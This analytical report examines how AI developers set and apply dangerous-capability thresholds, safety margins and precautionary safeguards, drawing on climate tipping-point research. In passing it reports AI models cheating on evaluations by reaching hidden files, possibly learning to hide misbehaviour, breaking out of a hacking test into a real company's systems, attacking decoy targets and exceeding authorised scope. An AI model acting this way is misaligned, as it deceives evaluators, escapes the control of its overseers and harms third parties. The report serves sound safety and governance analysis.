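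The highest and lowest readings differ by a factor of at least 24, or about four and a half doublings. If horizons double every four months, that is a year and a half of progress. METR had estimated the horizon of an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, at between 75 and 350 minutes. This range was also wide, but all of it lay below six hours, and METR judged the model a low-risk step from its predecessors.

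METR considers none of Sol's three readings robust. It still concluded that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research, and did not believe Sol met the "Critical" threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. It relied on other test scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI. This is a reasonable use of a prior, but the test that might have corrected the prior added little. The trend would also be least reliable when a model is far better than the trend predicts, which is the case that matters most.

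For some dangers, the cheating is itself evidence of capability. Finding an unintended way into a hidden file is much like hacking, so a run that fails to measure programming skill may reveal a more worrying one. METR took some reassurance from how openly Sol misbehaved, because it suggests OpenAI would notice worse behaviour too. If later models misbehaved much less, METR would worry that they had learned to hide it.

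### When tests show neither safety nor danger

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that its new model is dangerous. It runs a quick test that 99 per cent of dangerous models and 90 per cent of safe ones would pass. If the model fails, the chance that it is dangerous falls to about 2 per cent, but if it passes, the chance rises only to about 22 per cent.

The developer then runs a slow, realistic trial that would detect 30 per cent of dangerous models and wrongly flag 1 per cent of safe ones. A positive result would raise the chance that the model is dangerous to 89 per cent, but a negative one leaves it at 16 per cent, close to where the developer started. A model that passes the quick test, which could have shown it was safe by failing, and then gets a negative result in the trial falls in between. Anthropic (2026) calls this a "zone of ambiguity" and places its own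 models there for biological risk.

Quick tests were more useful when models were worse, because a model's failure was good evidence that it was safe. Trial results arrive late. Hong and colleagues' trial ended in August 2025, and they published it in February 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic had both released new models before the participants finished.

A test of intermediate difficulty would narrow the range most. If 95 per cent of dangerous models and only 10 per cent of safe ones would pass it, a pass would raise the chance that a model is dangerous from 20 per cent to 70 per cent, and a failure would lower it to about 1 per cent. To build such a test, researchers need to know which quick tasks predict success in the laboratory. Alongside each slow laboratory trial, they could give the same models many quick tasks and keep the tasks whose scores track how much people achieve with each model.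 The trial would then help evaluators judge later models as well as the ones it tested.

Larger trials would help too. Researchers would need about 350 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of a 6 per cent success rate. Counting the steps that people complete would require fewer participants, because even those who never finish provide data, but it is useful only if getting further makes eventual success more likely. Researchers could also keep a trial running and add new models as companies release them, as some medical trials do with new drugs. That would shorten the wait for results without making each trial less realistic.

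For tests of a model on its own, evaluators could raise the budget until scores level off, train the model on examples of the task to draw out any hidden ability, and fix tasks that allow cheating. These steps would strengthen the premises about elicitation and effort, but would do less for the premise that the test represents the threat, because the most direct check of that premise would be to attempt the dangerous act itself. No responsible researcher would ask novices to make a dangerous virus, though Hong and colleagues could ask them to work through a stand-in for the process.

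## How much safety margin does an uncertain threshold call for?

A developer that waits for a test to show a dangerous ability may act too late, because testers can miss part of what a model can do and safeguards take time to put in place. To allow for this, it can act at a lower level of ability. The safety margin is the distance it deliberately leaves between the level at which it acts and the level it believes to be dangerous. Climate scientists have better data on such margins than AI developers do and have argued about them for much longer.

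### Ranges for climate tipping points

*Exceeding 1.5°C global warming could trigger multiple climate tipping points* (Armstrong McKay, Staal and colleagues, 2022) combines studies of past climates, observations and models to estimate how much warming would tip each of the Earth's vulnerable systems. According to the Earth Commission's *Risk of passing multiple climate tipping points escalates above 1.5°C global warming* (2022), the study reviewed over 200 papers, and five tipping points were already at risk. A chapter of the Global Tipping Points Report 2025, *Status of Earth system tipping points* (Armstrong McKay, Buxton and colleagues, 2025), revises some of these estimates.

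Greenland's ice sheet shows how researchers arrive at a range. It partly collapsed in a warm period that began about 130,000 years ago, when the world was up to about 1.5°C warmer than before industrialisation. It may have lost more ice about 400,000 years ago, in a longer warm period that reached perhaps 2°C. Modest warming therefore seems to be enough to cause such losses if it lasts. In models, this happens because melting lowers the surface of the ice into warmer air, where it melts faster.

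In 2023, more than 120 scientists weighed the evidence on all the proposed climate tipping points and put the Greenland ice sheet's between 0.8 and 3°C of warming. In a newer model, Greenland loses nearly all its ice only at 3.2 to 3.4°C, and by 2025 further research had widened the range to 0.8 to 3.4°C.

For the West Antarctic ice sheet, the 2023 range for the threshold was 1 to 3°C of warming. Armstrong McKay, Buxton and colleagues now think even 1°C may not be safe in the long run, and suggest a precautionary limit of 0.5°C. The world has already warmed by 1.3 to 1.4°C, according to the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's *Bleaching, Melting, Slowing*. That is also above 1.2°C, the central estimate of the threshold for warm-water coral reefs.

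These ranges depend on expert judgement as well as measurement, since scientists have to decide which past periods resemble the present and which models to trust. They also rate their confidence that each system has a tipping point, and that confidence is high for both ice sheets. The rating covers only whether the ice can tip under plausible future conditions, not where the tipping point is or whether the ice will reach it.

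### The safe end of the range

One way to set a limit when the threshold is uncertain is to place it at the safe end of the range of uncertainty. Johan Rockström and colleagues did this in 2009 when they proposed a set of planetary boundaries, which are limits on human pressure on the Earth. They judged that the danger from carbon dioxide began somewhere between 350 and 550 parts per million, so they set the boundary at 350, even though the air already held about 387.

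Critics object that a boundary looks like a measurement but contains a value judgement about how much risk is acceptable. Rockström and colleagues had acknowledged that choosing a safe distance involves such a judgement, but readers can easily miss it when a boundary is published as a single number.

To see how much the judgement matters, suppose the West Antarctic threshold follows a bell curve centred on 2°C, with a 90 per cent chance of lying between 1 and 3°C. (The curve is an assumption, because the published range doesn't come with one.) The limit then depends on what chance of crossing the threshold people will accept:

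| Accepted chance of crossing | Limit on warming |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 2.0°C |
| 1 in 3 | 1.7°C |
| 1 in 20 | 1.0°C |
| 1 in 200 | 0.4°C |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.3°C below the pre-industrial level |

Every row uses the same science. Governments often plan around carbon budgets that give a 1 in 2 or 1 in 3 chance of exceeding a temperature target. Abrams, Armstrong McKay and colleagues (2025), in *Earth System Tipping Points and Risks*, contrast this with European insurers, which have to hold enough capital to survive all but a 1 in 200 year, and with nuclear plants, which engineers design for 1 in 10,000 hazards. (Those standards apply to each year, while an ice sheet can tip only once, so the comparison is loose.)

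The last row of the table can't be right, because the ice sheet survived for thousands of years at pre-industrial temperatures. A bell curve fitted to the middle of a range is a poor guide to its far ends, yet the strictest standards depend on those ends. The critics are therefore right that the evidence alone can't determine the limit. This is a reason to publish the accepted risk next to the limit, but it doesn't make the safe end of the range a bad choice.

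### Building a margin for AI

A limit on warming can stay in force for decades. With AI, a model just below the limit at one test may have a successor far above it before anyone can react. The margin has to cover growth during three periods: the interval between tests (I), the time to run the next test (T) and the time to respond to it (R). It also has to cover the elicitation gap (g), since other people may get more out of a model than the testers did. If ability doubles every d months,

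margin = 2^((I + T + R)/d) × g

Suppose a developer tests every six months, takes a month to run the tests and needs two more to put safeguards in place, nine months in all. If ability doubles every four months, it grows 4.8-fold in that time. If skilled users can also get twice as much out of a model as the testers did, the margin has to be 9.5-fold.

All of these inputs are assumptions. Four months is close to several recent estimates of the time horizon's doubling time, but the twofold gap is a guess, and there is no standard way to express an elicitation gap as a multiple. Changing only the doubling time, across METR's estimates of 89 to 196 days, would move the margin from about 17-fold to about 5-fold.

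With a 9.5-fold margin, a developer who believes models become dangerous at a time horizon of 167 hours, a month of human work, should act at about 18 hours. A margin works only if the test can still measure ability at the level that triggers action. METR's test barely can at 18 hours, since METR considers its measurements unreliable above 16 hours.

The response time is the easiest part to change. The margin grows to 54-fold if the safeguards take a year to build instead of two months, and shrinks to 6.7-fold if they are ready before the test. Preparing safeguards early therefore lets a developer set its limit higher at the same level of risk.

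The formula also assumes that the developer knows which level is dangerous. Suppose it knows only that the level lies between 16 and 4,096 hours, the range used earlier to compare forecasts. The planetary-boundaries rule would start from the lower end, 16 hours, and a 9.5-fold margin would put the limit at 1.7 hours. GPT-5 had passed that limit by August 2025, with a horizon of about three and a half hours. Starting from the range's geometric midpoint, 256 hours, would put the limit at 27 hours. The choice of starting point therefore changes the limit 16-fold, more than the 9.5-fold margin does.

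### Buffers in developers' policies

The first version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) mentioned a sixfold "scaling buffer". This is hard to compare with 9.5 because it refers to the scale of training, not ability, but one way is to calculate how long the buffer would last. Suppose it is measured in effective computation, which includes gains from better methods as well as more chips. If the computation in large training runs doubles every nine months and methods become three times as efficient each year, effective computation grows about 7.6-fold a year. A sixfold buffer then lasts between ten and eleven months, which covers the nine months in the example but leaves room for an elicitation gap of only 1.3. If methods become ten times as efficient each year, the higher estimate mentioned earlier, the buffer lasts less than seven months.

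In October 2024, Anthropic reported that it had not explicitly designed its tests in one domain to establish the sixfold margin. Its techniques could not confidently predict a buffer, so it had relied on observation and rough estimates. It considered the risk minimal because abilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale, but said that quantitative predictions might become necessary later. Smooth improvement was a fair reason for reassurance at the time, but any buffer also depends on it, because a sudden jump in ability could exceed a fixed margin of any size.

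The same update lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six, to avoid rushed elicitation. Some of Anthropic's earlier tests had left out basic techniques, such as having the model reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. If ability doubles every four months, the three extra months multiply the margin in the formula by 1.7. The longer interval therefore reduces the margin overall if the extra care shrinks the elicitation gap by more than that factor. Reducing the gap from fourfold to twofold would be enough, lowering the margin from 11.3 to 9.5.

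Google DeepMind intends to set its alert thresholds far enough below its capability thresholds to cover growth until the next regular test. With six months between tests and the same doubling time, that requires a 2.8-fold margin. The company would have to add more margin for the time spent testing and responding, and for the elicitation gap.

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) suggests a limit about halfway to the level of a human expert for models whose weights a developer plans to publish. This limit is easy to remember, but it leaves a safety margin of only a factor of two. If ability doubles every four months, that margin equals four months of progress, which is little for weights that users can keep improving and nobody can take back.

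Any fixed margin also becomes too narrow when progress speeds up. The UK AI Security Institute shortened its estimate of the doubling time for cyber tasks from eight months to 4.7, which raises the expected growth over nine months from 2.2-fold to 3.8-fold. In *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, Mehta (2026) proposes adapting an approach from banking, where regulators can require more capital while lending is growing quickly. AI developers would face stricter controls when abilities advance faster, measured over the previous few weeks to few quarters. A dangerous test result could tighten the controls immediately. The margin would then adjust to measured progress, though developers still couldn't predict the next jump from past progress.

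### Working back from harm

All these margins start from a level of ability that someone believes to be dangerous. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, suggest deriving that level from the risk of harm. A company or regulator first decides how much risk is acceptable, for example how far a model may raise the yearly chance of an attack that kills a thousand people. It then maps the ways a model could contribute to such an attack and works out the ability at which the risk would exceed the limit, which becomes the capability threshold.

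This makes the value judgement explicit so that people can debate it, but they may still disagree. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion per year, depending on the industry and country.

They also recommend that risk estimates inform capability thresholds without determining them. Risk is hard to estimate reliably because there have been few AI incidents to learn from, the most serious harms are rare or have never happened, and companies have a reason to produce low estimates. A test score is a cruder guide to danger, but evaluators can measure it more reliably.

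Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, tried to carry out this programme for the limits that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have published. They noticed that the companies' limits are of different kinds. OpenAI's cyber thresholds describe what a model can do, while the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework asks whether a model causes "additional expected harm at severe scale". To compare them, they calculate expected harm for each type of attack:

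expected harm = N × P × h

where N is the number of attempts a year, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds and h is the harm from each success. They subtract the harm that would occur without AI, add up the results for all types of attack, and multiply by a factor for how widely the model is available. That factor is 1 for public access through the developer's own servers, less than 1 for restricted access, and possibly more than 1 for published weights.

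Suppose criminals make 1,000 attempts a year, 2 per cent succeed, and each success costs $1 million. The expected harm is $20 million a year. If a model raises the attempts to 1,500 and the success rate to 4 per cent, the expected harm rises to $60 million, so the model adds $40 million. If restricted access cuts exposure to a tenth, the added harm falls to $4 million.

Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90 per cent interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They calculate that public access to a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview would add $67.9 billion a year. They use a benchmark of $1 billion, the amount of damage at which Californian law treats an incident as catastrophic. To keep the added cost below that, the developer would have to cut exposure to about 1.5 per cent of what public access allows.

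Most of the numbers behind this result are the authors' own assumptions, as they make clear. The conclusion that public access adds more than $1 billion in harm is better supported than the exact figure. About 73 per cent of the added harm comes from common attacks such as phishing, where AI also helps defenders. If defenders cancelled all of that harm, and the true cost of cybercrime were at the bottom of its interval, about $3.7 billion would remain.

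But the two figures aren't quite comparable. The legal figure of $1 billion refers to damage from one incident, whereas the $67.9 billion is the total for a year of attacks, most of them small. That total harm is large, but it doesn't show that any single attack would be catastrophic, let alone irreversible.

### Why cyber got a number and biology did not

Anterola and colleagues propose a minimum capability threshold for cyber attacks that doesn't come from the formula. They recommend extra safeguards once a model's success rate at completing the 32-step simulated network attack is distinguishable from zero, given a budget of 100 million tokens and a number of runs fixed in advance. They say they would keep this threshold even if the dollar figures changed. Their reason is that no model before 2026 had completed the whole attack, so the first success marks a real change in ability.

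One proposal uses a statistical test to confirm that the success rate is above zero, so that the result doesn't depend on one lucky run. But the test's lower bound is above zero after even a single success, so one complete attack always triggers the limit. That may be sensible, since a single success shows that the model can carry out the attack. The greater danger is missing a capability the model has. A model that succeeds one time in ten has a 35 per cent chance of failing all ten runs in a test, so the number of runs matters a great deal.

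The proposed limit also has no margin below it. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, completed none of ten attacks. Claude Mythos Preview, released in April, completed three of ten in the first reported test and six of ten in a later one. A developer that waited for the first success would have had no time to prepare. An alert based on the average number of steps could have gone off earlier, because Opus 4.6 already averaged 16.

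For biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues found no number they could defend. The number of attempts at a sophisticated biological attack is close to zero, nobody has observed how often a complete attempt succeeds, and the number of casualties is hypothetical. Experts can estimate all three quantities (N, P and h), but no data exist to show whether they are right. Criminals attack computers every day, so researchers can check their estimates for cyberattacks against records of real attacks and correct them.

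Biology also has no equivalent of the simulated network. Some tests of biological knowledge are no longer informative because models score near the maximum, and others cover only part of the process. Trials that measure how much experts gain from using a model come closest to covering the whole process, but Anterola and colleagues note that only Anthropic runs them, they follow no common standard, and outsiders can't repeat them.

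The process has several stages, and all of them have to succeed. If a model raises the chance of success at the planning stage from 50 to 100 per cent, it at most doubles the chance that the whole process succeeds. Scores on planning tests can therefore rise a lot while the overall danger changes little. Anterola and colleagues warn against taking too much comfort from this. Some stages can be completed in more than one way, which makes them weaker barriers than they seem, and automated laboratories may make the practical stages easier.

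If the evidence existed to set a biological limit, it might apply when a model doubles the chance of success in the 90th percentile of simulated cases, provided that the improvement comes at the stages that now hold attackers back. Using the 90th percentile instead of the average adds a margin for uncertainty in the estimates.

### Too wide or too narrow

A safety margin that is too narrow can let an irreversible harm happen. One that is too wide also causes problems, because safeguards refuse legitimate requests, including some from people who defend computers or develop vaccines, and strict security slows research. The people who have to enforce a limit may also stop supporting it if it takes effect years before any danger.

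Raman and colleagues describe two ways to compare an uncertain result with a limit, using either the central estimate or the upper end of the interval. The laboratory trial with novices shows how these can give different results. If the limit were a doubling of the chance of success at a typical task, the trial's central estimate of 1.4 times would be below it, but the upper end of the interval, 2.62 times, would be above it. Raman and colleagues recommend treating an overlap like this as a reason for a larger trial.

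The right safety margin depends on how bad a failure would be, by the same reasoning as the farmers' stopping rule. A developer should widen the margin until the drawbacks of another doubling outweigh the risk it removes. The 9.5-fold margin is about 3.25 doublings. If we treat this as a middle estimate, there is an even chance that the margin needed is larger. How much wider to make the margin then depends on how quickly the probability falls as the possible values get larger.

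Under a thin tail, the margin needed follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of one doubling. Under a heavy tail, the chance that a margin is too small merely halves with each doubling added. If the cost of one more doubling of margin is 1, the best margins are:

| Loss if the margin is too small | Thin tail | Heavy tail |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30-fold | 33-fold |
| 1,000 | 105-fold | 3,300-fold |
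| 1,000,000 | 320-fold | 3.3 million-fold |

The shape of the tail hardly matters when the loss is moderate, and a reasonable central estimate is enough, but when the loss is enormous, the shape matters more than everything else in the calculation. At four months per doubling, the last row means acting about three or about seven years before the dangerous level, depending on the curve. Both curves have the same middle estimate, and we can't tell from a handful of past models which is closer to the truth.

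Expected harm can hide the same difference. An expected loss of $1 billion a year could mean a thousand attacks that cost $1 million each, or a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of one that costs $1 trillion. The average is a good guide to the small attacks, because losses recur, insurers can spread them and defenders can learn from each one. With the large attack, most years would pass without loss, and the damage might be irreparable. Many regulators outside AI therefore set separate limits for accidents that kill one person and accidents that kill many.

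A developer can set a different margin for each response. Koessler and colleagues describe a system, common in other industries, with two limits on risk. A risk above the upper limit is unacceptable, and a company has to keep reducing a risk between the two limits until further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth. AI developers could similarly use wider margins for less expensive responses. If more frequent testing costs a hundredth as much as withholding a model, the loss is a hundred times larger relative to the cost of the response, so the second row of the table applies instead of the first. The developer should then start testing more often at a margin of at least 105-fold, and could wait until the margin is about 30-fold to withhold the model if it trusted the thin tail.

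## What happened when AI models reached the limits set for them?

A safety margin only helps if the developer acts when a model reaches it. Anthropic and OpenAI have published the most about how they made these decisions. In four of the nine decisions below, the developer could neither confirm nor rule out that the model had crossed the threshold.

| Date | Model | Capability threshold | Developer's finding |
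|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Helping people with basic technical training make weapons of mass destruction | Neither |
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | Helping novices make known biological or chemical weapons | Neither |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | Removing the bottlenecks to large-scale hacking | Neither |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Doing all the work of a junior AI researcher | Not crossed, but hard to rule out |
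| 7 August 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Attacking many well-defended systems unaided | Neither |
| 1 September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | The same | Crossed |
| 22 September 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | Helping experts make novel weapons; doubling the pace of AI progress | Not crossed |
| 9 November 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.2 | Doubling the pace of AI progress | Not crossed, but uncertain |
| 10 November 2026 | Anthropic's future models | The same | Crossed, by expectation |

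### How the developers decided

Anthropic had judged Claude 3.7 Sonnet to be well below its threshold for weapons-related capabilities. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the next model, Claude Opus 4, did clearly better on some of the tests, and some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tried. Anthropic was still evaluating Opus 4 when it released the model, so it applied a stricter set of safeguards, ASL-3, as a precaution. It ruled out the need for the next set, ASL-4.

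OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels of dangerous capability. A model at the High level makes existing routes to severe harm significantly easier, and a model at the Critical level opens a new route with no ready precedent. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The framework tracks only dangers whose harm would be immediate or have no feasible remedy, so OpenAI considers irreversibility when choosing what to limit.

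OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High for biology and chemistry, and GPT-5.3-Codex as High for hacking. In each model's system card (the safety report released with it), OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level.

Anthropic reached a verdict on Claude Opus 4.6 but admitted that ruling out that a model had crossed the threshold was becoming increasingly difficult and required more subjective judgement than it would like. It therefore published a report on the risk that the model would sabotage the company's work, although its policy required one only for models past the threshold.

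On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. Less than four weeks later, on 1 September, it published *Path to Astra* (2026), which gives the evidence that settled the question. Astra scored 100 per cent on a test of exploiting known flaws. Some of the answers might have been in its training data, so OpenAI built another test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led trials, it also turned unknown flaws in a well-defended browser and operating system into working attacks.

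Biological tests can't come as close to the real act, and Anthropic answered the question it had left open for Opus 4 only for a later model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, released sixteen months after Opus 4, concludes that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. "With some uncertainty", it places the model below the next threshold, at which a model could replace the rare experts needed to develop a novel weapon. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 placed that model between the same two thresholds, partly because it still had several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below the second. It also reported no sustained doubling of the pace of development that could be attributed to AI.

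By November, Anthropic had changed its mind about the doubling. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces the change through three versions of the prospectus for the company's stock market listing. On 26 October, Anthropic warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November, it added that this had happened before. On 10 November, it said it had met the threshold, basing this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. A day earlier, it had judged that its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold.

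The two statements are compatible because Anthropic's policy counts a doubling the company expects as well as one it observes. This is sensible, since by the time test scores show faster progress, the research that produced it is over. But a forecast is harder to check than a score, and Anthropic withheld some of its forecasts from the public.

Observers disagree about whether some limits have already been reached. METR, which had seen the unredacted version of Anthropic's August risk report, calculated from the report's figures that progress was running at 1.97 times the baseline. It thought Anthropic could plausibly have crossed the threshold by 15 July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. Distinguishing 1.97 from the threshold of 2 would require a remarkably precise measure of research progress. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*,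 the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) accepts the verdict that the November model is below the novel-weapons threshold, but not that it is below the one for AI research.

### What precaution can and cannot settle

Precautionary activation means applying safeguards before knowing whether a model needs them. Anthropic's policy in 2025 more or less required this. When Anthropic released Opus 4, it explained that a model had to have the stricter safeguards unless the company had determined that the model was sufficiently far below the threshold.

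The case for applying safeguards when a developer can't rule out that a model has reached a threshold is strong if the safeguards are a small burden. If they impose 1 unit of burden and would prevent 100 units of harm from a dangerous model, they are worth applying whenever the chance of danger is above 1 per cent. A developer who can't rule out a threshold will usually put the chance higher than that. Applying safeguards early also gives the developer practice. Anthropic used the launch of Opus 4 to find and fix weaknesses in safeguards that it expected to need soon, and it kept the option of removing them if the model proved to be below the threshold.

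Precautions are harder to justify when they require greater sacrifices. If the only adequate response is to stop developing the model, at a loss of 50 units, the same reasoning requires a chance of danger above 50 per cent. Being unable to rule out danger is then not enough to justify stopping, and the developer needs to know whether the model is dangerous, which its tests failed to establish.

A developer that adopts stricter safeguards as a precaution must still rule out the need for even stricter ones. Anthropic could release Opus 4 under ASL-3 only because it had decided that the model did not need ASL-4. As models improve, the same difficulty returns at the next threshold, where the safeguards are more demanding and may not exist yet.

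The safeguards also cover only the dangers their designers had in mind. Opus 4's real-time conversation filters at first screened only for help with biological weapons, and its security measures were designed to stop criminals, but not the most capable states, from stealing the model's weights.

Developers can make precautions less inconvenient by varying them between users. For example, Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards for biology and hacking, while organisations have to apply for access to Mythos. Approved researchers avoid most of the inconvenience, but everyone else still has some harmless requests refused.

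### A weak case for joint action

Anthropic had also hoped that if a model crossed one of its thresholds, the company could use its evidence to persuade governments and other developers to act. In February 2026, it reported that this had largely failed. Some models had clearly approached a threshold, but the company couldn't show that they had passed it, as with the biological tests in its "zone of ambiguity". Anthropic took precautions itself, but its uncertainty left it with what it called a "weak external case" for industry-wide action.

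Someone who thinks a model has a 20 per cent chance of being dangerous may gladly pay for safeguards. But if they ask a competitor to do the same, the competitor can answer that the model is probably safe.

Anthropic gave two further reasons for changing course: governments had come to care more about competitiveness than safety, and no single company could implement the strongest safeguards. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that protecting model weights against the most capable states was "currently not possible".

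The third version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published that month, therefore separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic no longer promises to hold back a model if it can't keep the risk acceptable. Instead it publishes nonbinding safety goals and, every three to six months, a report on the overall risk from its models, with outside review in some circumstances.

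Anthropic also changed some of its thresholds. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that it removed the threshold for doing a junior researcher's work and kept only the more distant one for doubling the pace of progress. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had said it was becoming hard to rule out that its models had reached the first. In May it also revised the threshold for novel weapons to more closely match the threat it was worried about.

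OpenAI soon took a similar step. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company began rewriting its safety framework as models approached the framework's thresholds. OpenAI presented the rewrite as extending the framework to cover training as well as release.

A developer might rewrite a limit because it has learned more about the danger, or because the limit has become burdensome to follow. Outsiders can't easily tell these motives apart. Whatever the motive, dropping a threshold just as it becomes hard to show that a model hasn't reached it deserves more suspicion than adding requirements.

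Williams and Freund worry most about the loss of Anthropic's promise to pause. A pause would have been a credible sign that Anthropic thought the danger was serious, and it might have spurred others to act. Admitting to unacceptable risk in a report but releasing the model anyway would not have the same effect. Other developers, many of whom modelled their policies on Anthropic's, might now weaken their own. Anthropic also still sets most of its own goals and judges its own progress.

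They nevertheless became more favourable to the change after studying it. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep. The old policy also gave the company a reason not to declare a threshold crossed if doing so would trigger very costly safeguards or a pause. When it was unclear whether a threshold had been crossed, the company could always find reasons to wait.

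Holden Karnofsky, who led work on the new policy, makes a similar defence in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He stresses that the old policy had always allowed Anthropic to revise its main commitments if other developers did not make similar ones, though he grants that people could easily think the company had bound itself. Some critics say its staff encouraged this impression. One commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalls employees describing the policy as an explicit commitment that outsiders should hold the company to. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a longer critique, asks how far Anthropic had benefited from people's trust in promises it then abandoned.

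Karnofsky seems to be right about the text, but that doesn't answer the critics, who are complaining about what people were told it meant. For joint action, what people were told matters more, because a competitor deciding whether to hold back has to predict what Anthropic will do.

### When the test does the damage

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking skill broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Astra was not involved. Tests are meant to reveal dangerous capabilities safely, but testing a capable enough model is itself dangerous.

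Good elicitation makes a model more likely to get past the limits of a test, because testers give the model tools and time, switch off its safeguards and urge it to succeed. They rely on barriers around the test to contain the model, but a hacking test measures how well the model can get through barriers.

Ruling out a low success rate also takes hundreds or thousands of runs. If each run has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing real damage outside the test, the chance of such damage happening at least once is 10 per cent over 100 runs and 95 per cent over 3,000. Better containment reduces the risk per run, but the more a test cuts a model off from realistic targets, the less it shows about real attacks.

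OpenAI responded to the break-in by pausing some of its work. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that the company first stopped its research models from running code or using tools that could reach the internet, then gradually restored these abilities under tighter controls. It also paused reinforcement learning, one kind of training, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the company had never before paused any part of its development over safety.

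Because of Astra's test results, OpenAI also paused internal work on the model that did not yet meet stricter security rules. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggests this could be the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing one of its own models because of the model's hacking skill.

OpenAI's framework goes further than that on paper, requiring the company to halt development of a model that reaches the Critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI never publicly said that it was in that position. In August it had not found that Astra had crossed the threshold, and by the time it did, it considered its safeguards sufficient for release. (Fortune reported in August that OpenAI had already found the risk to be Critical, but the company said only that Astra "may meet" the threshold.) A rule that takes effect when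 a threshold is crossed leaves the developer to decide what to do while it can't tell whether the model has crossed it. OpenAI did pause a good deal of work, but it chose which work to pause and for how long.

OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring takes roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as running the monitored models. OpenAI also built decoy targets to see whether models would attack the systems around a test instead of doing the task. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack them in 56 per cent of trials, while Astra never did.

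That is a large improvement, unless Astra had learned to recognise such tests. It may also not carry over to later models. In September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out safeguards for each stage of a model's life, beginning with containment during research.

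Anthropic also cited incidents in hacking tests as the reason it raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models from "very low" to "low".

Late in the year, Anthropic slowed down too. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company delayed the start of training for its next frontier model from November to January and moved more than 100 extra staff to safety work. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no incident had prompted this. Eadicicco (2026) writes in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company paused the general release of new advanced models.

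So the company that had dropped its promise to pause delayed its work anyway, which gives some support to those who thought the promise mattered less than it seemed. But the delay was short, since six weeks is about a third of a doubling at a rate of one doubling every four months. Amodei considered it substantial because the leading American developers are often only a few months apart. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) had reported three weeks earlier that, according to METR, Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year before.

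### Why uncertainty weakens agreement

Developers might cooperate better if they knew where the danger was. The economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg tested a similar idea about climate change, using groups of ten people playing for real money. *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012) describes the first experiment.

Each player had ten chips worth €0.10 each and ten worth €1 each, and could keep them or put them into a common pool. Every chip in the pool paid each of the ten players €0.05. If the pool held fewer than 150 chips at the end, a disaster cost every player €15. Players could first propose a target for the group and pledge an amount, but neither was binding.

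When everyone knew that the threshold was 150, groups usually avoided disaster. They also usually avoided it when the loss could be anywhere from €10 to €20. But when the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, groups contributed far too little.

The incentives explain why. Suppose the threshold is known and the others have contributed enough that one player's full share would bring the pool to exactly 150. If that player keeps back a single €1 chip, they gain €0.95 and lose €15, so nobody who trusts the others would do it.

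If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from 100 to 200, and the pool is in that range, keeping back one chip raises the chance of disaster by only 1 percentage point. That costs the player €0.15 on average. The player also loses a €0.05 payment, which brings the total to €0.20, well below the €1 that the player keeps. Contributing the chip would have been worth ten times €0.20, or €2, to the group. Each player therefore gains by holding back, even though they would all be best off if everyone contributed everything.

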